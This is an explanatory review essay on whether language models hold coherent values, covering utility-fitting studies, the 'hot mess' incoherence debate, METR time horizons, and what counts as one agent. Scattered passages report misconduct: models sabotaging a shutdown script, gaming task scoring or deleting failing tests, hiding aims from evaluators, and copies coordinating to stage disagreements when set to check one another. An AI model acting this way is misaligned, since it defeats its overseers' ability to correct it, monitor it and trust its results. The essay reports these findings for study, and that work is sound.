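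The order of the options matters because models can have a habit of picking one letter. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly tended to answer B. If a model always answers A, each outcome wins half the trials across both orders. Mazeika's team interprets this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a model with a gap in its preferences could give the same answers. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, the only way to distinguish indifference from a gap is to slightly improve one of the options.

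Since the same question can get different answers, the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², and assumes that the outcome with the higher draw wins. The chance that the language model picks x over y is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

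where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a flat in New York has mean 1.5 and variance 0.64, and a kayak has mean 0.5 and variance 0.36. The difference in means is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the language model should pick the flat 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the answers. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far.

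### The claim that coherence rises with scale

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of high-scoring models more accurately than those of low-scoring ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

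For each nationality, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as highly as ten American lives. The researchers note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they conclude that value systems have emerged in AI models "in a meaningful sense".

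The measures support a narrower claim. The test of predictive accuracy used new pairs, but the outcomes in them came from the same list of 500 and had already appeared in other pairs. The test therefore doesn't show what the model would say about an outcome outside the list. The measure of completeness was how decisively a model chose, so it counts indifference as a missing preference. GPT-4o also discounted delayed money hyperbolically. Mazeika's team interprets this as giving weight to the distant future, but the same pattern underlies people's preference reversals.

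It is also unclear what the utilities belong to. When the researchers told a model to answer separately as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump, the two sets of utilities had a correlation of only 0.13. The utilities may therefore describe the character a model is playing rather than everything the model can do (a later section covers characters).

### Seven versions of one outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to outcomes outside the original list. If a model prefers a decent flat to a kayak, it should also prefer a better flat to the kayak. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list, making a seven-tier "ladder" for each. They left out outcomes with no clear better or worse version, such as jobs, and those that differ only in an amount of money. GPT-5.5 then checked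 the ladders, and 100 of 146 passed all its tests.

The researchers compared every tier of every ladder with the same 30 statements, using 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement produced a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls from one tier to the next. The following invented curve, adapted from one of their examples, fails.

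| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The curve fails because tier 5, the better outcome, wins one fewer trial than tier 4. The closest curve that never falls replaces both win rates with 0.475 and accounts for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the original. A strict test therefore gives this nearly perfect curve the same result as a random one. Chance alone could cause such a dip. If the model's true win rate were 0.5 at both tiers and all trials were independent, tier 5 would win fewer trials than tier 4 about 44 per cent of the time.

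Chance is a weaker explanation for the real results. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so repeating a question adds little randomness, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. A dip in such a curve means the model picks tier 4 over the comparison statement but picks the statement over tier 5. In direct comparisons between tiers, nearly all the models picked the better tier at least 94 per cent of the time, which puts tier 5 above tier 4 and completes a cycle.

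The table covers OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, which come in three sizes, and gives the share of curves that passed. With reasoning on, a model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These figures understate how coherent the models are from one tier to the next. A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of a dip at each of the six steps would pass only 0.95⁶, or 74 per cent, of its curves, about the same as Mini with reasoning on. By the same calculation, Nano without reasoning would dip at about one step in five, a serious failure to follow the order. Mazeika and colleagues found so few cycles in large models partly because they sampled triples from a varied list. Items as different as a kayak, an asteroid strike and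 a federal tax are easier to keep in order than neighbouring tiers on a ladder.

Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. Mini beat the largest GPT-5.4 model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, passed 60.0 per cent of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model passed with reasoning. But developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, a process called distillation, so a small model's consistency may come from a larger one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation itself might make values more coherent. Their test was also stricter than Mazeika's, and only a few of the models they studied form a series of sizes. Their results show that a larger model can be less coherent than a smaller one, but don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

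Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models and raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 76.0 to 80.1 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

A high score can also come from curves that never rise. If a comparison statement is so attractive that it beats all seven tiers, the curve stays at zero and passes. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1 per cent of curves passed but only 58.0 per cent had a statistically detectable upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. Such passes are not evidence of incoherence, because a person who would rather prevent an asteroid strike than own any flat would also produce a curve that stays at zero. But part of the score reflects how far apart the outcomes were.

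To check whether the models responded to the tiers at all, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80 per cent of the tier–statement pairs and used it to predict the rest. Knowing the tier improved the predictions for 95 per cent of ladders, so the models' preferences usually move in the right direction, even where they violate the exact order. The pass rate was lowest for religion and personal freedom, which Ajayi and colleagues attribute to disagreement in the text the models learned from. But only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom, so these ladders could easily be unusual.

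### Longer answers and prices

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether the values inferred from a model's answers depend on the length of those answers. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose their health status, where one choice favours honesty and courage and the other favours privacy and independence. In one version, the model simply chose. In the other, it wrote five, ten or twenty arguments, starting with those based on the values it ranked highest. The values they inferred from the short answers correlated only weakly with those from the long ones. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences made the two sets of values modestly more consistent.

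The tests covered five small model families, so larger models might do better. To order its arguments by importance, a model must also report on its values as well as apply them, and it could fail at the reporting. But a model's values need to stay consistent when the answer format changes like this if they are to predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations, where answers are seldom single letters.

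A language model's numerical answers can also contradict each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the user would pay for each option, and also how much the price of one option would have to change for the user to have no preference between two. Suppose a model's answers to the first question are $260 for room A, which costs $200, and $340 for room B, which costs $250. The user would gain $60 from A and $90 from B, so the model should answer the second question by saying that the price of B would have to rise by $30. An answer of −$20 would reverse the model's advice, because it implies that A is the better choice at current prices.

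Ford's team asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They then found the dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. For flights and apartments, the remaining errors were typically between 2 and 6 per cent of the price. For hotels, they were 19 to 45 per cent, depending on the model. The two ways of asking produced significantly different answers in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, and answers that clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13 per cent.

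These answers concern the user's preferences, not the model's own. A travel agent with settled values can still give inconsistent estimates of what a client would pay, so the study isn't direct evidence of whether a model has one set of values. It also had no human comparison, although people are known to give inconsistent prices when the question changes. But it shows that a utility function fitted to a model's answers to one kind of question may not match its answers to another kind. Researchers who fit utilities to forced choices need to check for the same problem.

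### Rewards that do not improve the work

People usually work harder for outcomes they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted each model's utilities for four kinds of outcome: political policies, and saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various nationalities, and animals of various species.

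The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Some of these choices were easy to predict, because many of the outcomes included a number of lives, and the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. But the utilities also predicted 92.1 per cent of choices between policies, which included no such numbers.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair of entries was for the same task, but one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without access to the promised outcomes.

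If the preferred outcomes had motivated better work, those entries should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2 per cent of the time (margin of error 48.7 to 53.6 per cent). Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges to test other changes to the prompt.

| Difference between the two prompts | Compared side | Wins for that side |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranks high or low | High-ranked reward | 51.2% |
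| With or without a plea for the greatest effort | With the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" at the task | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful consequence or no stated consequence | Harmful consequence | 40.5% |

The plea also changed features of the text that can be measured without a judge's opinion. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred reward made them less than two words longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

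### What the null result can show

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Here a plea beat the ordinary prompt 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Rewards from the top of a model's ranking did no better than the ordinary prompt, and the plea's success makes it unlikely that the models were already doing their best. Larger differences in utility between the two rewards did not produce a reliable advantage either, and turning on reasoning for the essays made no difference.

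The margin of error does not rule out a small effect. The judges declared ties in 54 per cent of the pairs, and Zhou and Ackerman excluded these from the win rate. If a reward improved the writing too little for the judges to notice, the improvement would not have shown up in the result. But the experiment makes a large average effect on these tasks very unlikely.

The lack of an effect is harder to explain. A model might really prefer that one policy become law but not believe a sponsor who promises to enact it in exchange for an essay. The same problem arises with the dog that walks past its food. The models did worse work when the prompt described harmful consequences, which suggests that they did not simply ignore this part of it. But they could have learned to react to any mention of harm without believing that the harm would happen.

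The models might also be pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers measured. If a model's main goal is to do what the user asks, a plea changes what the user is asking for, but a promised donation to save giraffes does not. Treating the language model as a single agent with this goal would predict both the null result and the effect of the plea. Because this explanation was proposed after the results, it needs a new test. A user could ask for a quick, rough draft when an outcome the model ranks highly depends on a polished one. If the model's ranking of outcomes motivates its behaviour, it should write a more polished draft than when nothing depends on the draft.

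Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a worrying preference in a forced-choice test is not necessarily a safety problem, because it may not motivate the model to do anything. This is a reasonable warning against treating every fitted utility as a desire. But effort is only one kind of behaviour, and they acknowledge that preferences might matter in other settings or in the most advanced models, which they did not test. A model that ranks one nationality's lives above another's could cause harm when it chooses whom to help, even if offering it rewards does not improve the essays it writes.

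### When preferences predict choices

Some evidence supports that distinction. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked when a model's preferences predict its later behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, they found that donation advice and refusals followed the preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising on a donation and refusing a request both involve choosing between outcomes, much as a forced choice does, but translating a text does not.

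Mazeika's team found something similar with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than choices between two letters, but these answers are still only statements about an imagined situation.

In games, a model's choices affect both it and its partner, at least within the rules. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions and uses them to predict choices in the final round of each game. Since there are no later rounds to plan for, poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from the models' choices. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own payoff, while for the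 partner's payoff and the environment it depended on the game and the model. A forecaster therefore can't assume that stated preferences will predict behaviour, even when that behaviour is itself a choice.

Training can also change a model's stated preferences without making its behaviour follow them more closely. Mazeika's team trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new forced-choice questions from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But on open questions, the share of answers that matched the model's own highest-utility option fell slightly, from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. A developer who checked the training only with forced choices would have missed how loosely the open answers followed them.

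### Five meanings of "one set of values"

The claim that a model has one set of values can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

| What the claim might mean | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking fits its choices between listed outcomes | Strong for capable models | Mazeika and colleagues; Zhou and Ackerman |
| The ranking extends to better and worse versions of the outcomes | Usually in direction, often not in exact order | Ajayi and colleagues |
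| The same values appear in short and long answers | Weak in the small models tested | Nair and Wang |
| The ranking predicts advice, refusals and moves in games | Mixed | Slama and colleagues; *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* |
| Highly ranked outcomes motivate better work | None found | Zhou and Ackerman |

The study by Ford and colleagues doesn't belong in any row, because a model's estimates of a user's preferences can be inconsistent whatever values the model has.

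An observer should use a model's fitted utilities to predict which of two policies it will pick in a forced choice. The utilities may also help predict which charity the model will recommend, but the observer should first check them against some actual recommendations. Whether the prompt asks for the model's best work is a better predictor of how good its next grant summary will be than what the sponsor has promised to fund.

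## A language model's errors on long tasks

The experiments on stated preferences asked for short answers, one question at a time. A language model that works on a program for days makes thousands of decisions, and treating it as a single agent predicts them well only if they keep serving the same goals. Many writers on AI risk expect more capable systems to act more like single agents, partly because of the coherence theorems that Thornley criticised. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite in his "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The main measure in this debate is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts at the same task. Critics prefer other measures, and the choice of measure affects whether more capable systems appear more or less coherent.

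### The hot mess survey

Sohl-Dickstein doubted one step in the familiar argument that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue that goal relentlessly, with disastrous results. Humans are the most intelligent animals we know of, yet they constantly undermine their own plans.

To test whether others shared this impression, Sohl-Dickstein asked four people to list AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five raters then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six different raters ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reprints the coherence question, which described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being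 a self-undermining "hot mess".

One group of raters judged intelligence and another judged coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities rated more intelligent were rated less coherent. AI models also seemed much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and it is weak evidence. The eleven raters all knew Sohl-Dickstein, and all had or were working towards a doctorate. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the three versions of the question have different answers. A sea anemone's behaviour, like that of Dennett's lectern, is easy to explain by one simple goal, whereas a crow may have several goals that people don't recognise. The crow would then look less coherent even if it pursued its goals more effectively. The list of institutions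 has a further problem, because if either intelligence or single-mindedness can make an organisation famous, the two will tend to be negatively related among famous organisations, even if unrelated in general.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele's team, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements. They gave a language model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of single attempts around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total, added up over all the questions in a set:

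$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}\qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, of which A is correct. Model X is wrong 6 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. Model Y usually gives the same wrong answer. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the squared distance between a wrong answer and the right one is 2. X's mean squared error is therefore 0.06 × 2 = 0.12. Its average answer is (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), and the squared distance from that average to the right answer is 0.06² + 3 × 0.02², or about 0.005. This is the squared bias, and the rest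 of the error is variance.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in 100 attempts | 94 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 10 A, 90 B |
| Error | 0.12 | 1.80 |
| Bias² | 0.005 | 1.62 |
| Variance | 0.115 | 0.18 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.96 | 0.10 |

X's answers vary less than Y's, but X still scores close to the maximum because it has so little bias. This example uses squared error. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version for their main results. Under that version, X would score about 1.00 and Y about 0.11.

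### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so these models are now several generations old. The tasks were general-knowledge questions from MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. On one disconnection question, which the team picked because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

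For every model, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. This could be partly because models think longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. When the team instead raised the limit on how long a model could reason, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

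*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result of the comparison within questions. A long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, so the result may come from the questions rather than the models. A model might also reason for longer because it was already close to evenly split between two answers. Either way, longer reasoning still predicts scattered errors, but it doesn't follow that cutting the reasoning short would make the errors more consistent.

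The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased. The team infers that the networks learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. RobertM, in the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that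 the smallest networks missed the lowest point because they were unable to reach it, not because they were aiming at something else.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's squared bias is 0.2 and its variance is 0.3, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.13. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

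Averaging can make a model's answers steadier, but it doesn't make them consistent with one another. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked recent models for figures about census areas and the smaller areas inside them. Even after averaging over several runs, the figures for the small areas did not add up to the figure for the whole. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations of a perfectly consistent model with the same amount of random variation, and none produced contradictions as large as the real models did.

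### A ratio that rises as models improve

RobertM's main complaint is that error-incoherence does not measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would get almost the maximum score, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score close to 0. Hägele's team replies that it wanted to know what a model's errors look like, not how often they happen. The team still considers a high score reassuring, because a high-scoring model that strays from its intended goal would probably not pursue the same alternative every time.

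Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested the calculation in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by running invented answers through the team's own code. A model that gave the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000, while one that spread its answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, which counts as more coherent on this measure.

The problem also affects the comparison between sizes. Graham and colleagues show that the logarithmic score for a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers.

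| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer every time | 40 | 5 |
| Questions where the usual answer is right | 60 | 95 |
| How often the model departs from its usual right answer | 1 time in 5 | 1 time in 10 |
| Answers that differ from the usual one | 120 | 95 |
| Wrong answers in total | 520 | 145 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.23 | 0.66 |

The large model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, yet its error-incoherence is almost three times the small model's. It correctly answers most of the questions that the small model always got wrong, so it makes fewer consistent errors.

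Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* with four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same happened on GPQA. This is good evidence that the larger models in these families were more consistent, even on hard questions.

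This criticism applies less to the finding about long reasoning. The flaw raises the score when accuracy goes up, but accuracy was lower on the questions that took longer, and it hardly differed between long and short attempts at the same question. If two groups of attempts contain the same number of wrong answers, the group with the higher score must contain more answers that differ from the usual one.

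### Answers, goals and hidden aims

Even a perfect measure of how inconsistent a model's answers are would not measure how inconsistent its goals are. A footballer who picks a corner at random for each penalty will sometimes miss to the left and sometimes to the right, but wants to score every time. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia makes a consistent mistake, but no goal explains it. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the pursuit of a wrong goal, but on an exam bias may show only a gap in knowledge.

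Models' behaviour can also vary because their instructions are unclear. Graham and colleagues describe experiments in which models sabotaged a script that would shut them down, despite being told to allow the shutdown. The sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. To exclude such cases, Graham's team wrote 175 short questions that each have one clear reading and an answer that matters, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another language model grouped the replies so that no single agent could sincerely hold views from two different groups at once.

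The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models with extra training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, did much worse, so the test can detect incoherence. But it uses questions on which a sensible model should not waver, so the result does not show that the standard models are coherent in general. The questions also take only a moment to answer, whereas Hägele's strongest result concerns long reasoning.

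RobertM raises a more serious worry, that a model hiding its aims would behave well in tests and pursue its own goal elsewhere. Tests would then find few errors of either kind. The team replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. That is true by definition, but the bias would appear in the data only if the researchers tested the model in a situation where it acted on its hidden goal. None of the experiments tried to create such a situation.

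The team accepted some of the criticism. An earlier version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the measure "incoherence", and one of the researchers acknowledged that the name had confused readers. The measure doesn't show how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt are related. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe their results as one piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that developers didn't train for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that models may still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers trained them for.

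### How long models can stay on a task

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task models can complete. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt each task about six times. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

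GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In November 2026 METR published new measurements on longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

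Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a model fails as soon as it makes one mistake it can't repair, and that such a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour's worth of human work. A horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes then means a 26 per cent chance of a fatal mistake per hour, and a horizon of 40 hours means a 1.7 per cent chance. Fatal mistakes overall have become much rarer, whatever share of the remaining ones is random.

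METR's data also bear on whether failures are random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its error-incoherence would be only 0.17 by the squared-error formula, counting each attempt as a success or a failure. Most of its failures would then be predictable from the task. But this calculation treats two failed attempts as consistent even if they failed in quite different ways.

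The exact time horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if it were as large as the differences between people. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

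According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had exploited the scoring. That lowers the real horizon, but a model that works through a long task and finds a way to get the points without doing the job looks more like an agent with the wrong goal than a hot mess.

Models have also improved less at work that cannot be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may reflect poor judgement more than shifting goals, since a model can keep trying to design a useful evaluation without knowing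 what would make one useful.

### Ability and the use of ability

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They first measured how well a model did each part of a task alone, then calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. For example, if a task has three steps and a model gets each right 90 per cent of the time when tested on that step alone, it should complete the whole task about 73 per cent of the time. If it completes the task only 50 per cent of the time, it isn't fully using its abilities.

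The tasks required models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to gather information, think hard and carry out plans. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed. Each model's shortfall was fairly similar across tasks and was distinct from its performance, which suggests that goal-directedness is a trait separate from skill. Encouraging or discouraging prompts changed the shortfall only moderately.

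A commenter on Everitt and Shah's post *GDM paper* pointed out that this method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts. The commenter also suspected that scheming would require a different kind of goal-directedness, one that involves working out which intermediate steps serve a hidden aim. The models Everitt's team tested are also too old to show how fully current models use their abilities.

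*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep to an explicit goal when exposed to competing ones. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software to help it act as an agent, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more as they became more likely to continue patterns in the preceding text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a simpler test, in which a model had to reach a target on a grid. The model did worse on harder grids, but changing a grid without making it harder had little effect, as one would expect if the model was heading for the target but sometimes made mistakes.

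A large software project would require much more sustained work. Suppose a model, supervised by an engineer, translates a program of half a million lines into another programming language, and the new program works. A model that was a hot mess could hardly have kept that many lines consistent.

Translating a program is an unusually favourable task, however, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a strict compiler (the software that turns code into a form a computer can run) rejects many kinds of mistake before the code runs. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long task unless something corrects it, and here the compiler, the old program and the engineer could all do so. Success would therefore show that the whole system had pursued one goal, but not that the model would have done so alone.

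### Findings that would favour each side

Hägele's method would be more informative on the longest tasks current models can manage. Researchers could give a model the same week-long job 30 times and compare how the failed attempts end. The hot mess theory would gain support if the failures differed, for example if one attempt left the program half finished, another corrupted the data and a third solved a different problem. The support would be stronger if such differences became more frequent in larger models, in a direct count of disagreements and not only as a share of error.

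If most of the failures end in the same way, the model may have a wrong goal or may lack some ability. Changing the conditions would help to tell these apart, as the price rise did at the lunch stall. Suppose a model that has to make a program pass its tests usually deletes the tests it can't pass, and researchers then make deletion impossible. A model whose goal is a high score should look for another trick, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program, while a model that only has a habit of deleting tests should not.

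Testing for hidden aims requires comparing how a model behaves when it has reason to think someone is watching with how it behaves when it doesn't. A single concealed goal becomes a serious explanation if the behaviour changes in the same direction across many unrelated tasks, while changes that have nothing in common support the hot mess theory.

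## Copies, characters and teams of AI agents

To test a language model for hidden aims, researchers compare its behaviour in different conversations, so they must first decide what counts as the same agent across them. The question hardly arises with people. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) points out that nobody who reads that Reinhold Messner reached the summit of Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there. In an AI system, a developer can separate these things by running a thousand copies of a model at once, having one model play several characters, or moving a character to another model.

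Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, so a logger should count trunks, but someone studying a disease of the roots should treat the grove as one plant. Likewise, the best unit for modelling an AI system depends on what one wants to predict.

### Four candidates for the agent

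Suppose an online furniture shop has an AI assistant called Juno. Juno is a persona, a character that a language model produces by following the shop's instructions. Ten copies of the model run at once, each talking to one customer, while a program assigns customers to copies and stores notes for later conversations. The agent could be a single conversation, the weights that all the copies share (the numbers that training adjusts), the persona, or the program that runs the copies.

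Each candidate leads to different predictions. The third column assumes that the agent wants to continue existing, which may not be true of any of the candidates.

| If the agent is | It remembers | It would try to prevent | It would cooperate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | What that conversation contains | The end of the conversation | Other copies, when it benefits |
| The weights | What the model learned in training | Deletion or retraining | All copies of the model, even at rival shops |
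| The persona | Whatever history the instructions give Juno | A rewrite of Juno's character | Every Juno, whichever model produces it |
| The program | All the stored notes | Loss of the notes | Its own ten copies, as parts of one plan |

Suppose Juno negotiates the price of chairs with a supplier's assistant, Max, which runs on the same weights. If the weights are the agent, Juno and Max may bargain less hard than two unrelated agents would, but if the persona or the program is the agent, they should bargain just as hard. An experimenter could move Max to a different model, keep everything else the same, and see whether the bargaining changes.

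The answer matters for safety because many proposals rely on one AI system checking or arguing against another. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. The fight is usually choreographed rather than real, because you know too much about what each hand will do. Two copies of a model might likewise stage a disagreement. They could also coordinate without communicating. If two copies must choose the same password from two options, and each chooses the first 90 per cent of the time, they will match 82 per cent of the time. Kulveit thinks AI systems could coordinate more reliably by treating their own inclinations as evidence of what similar systems will do.

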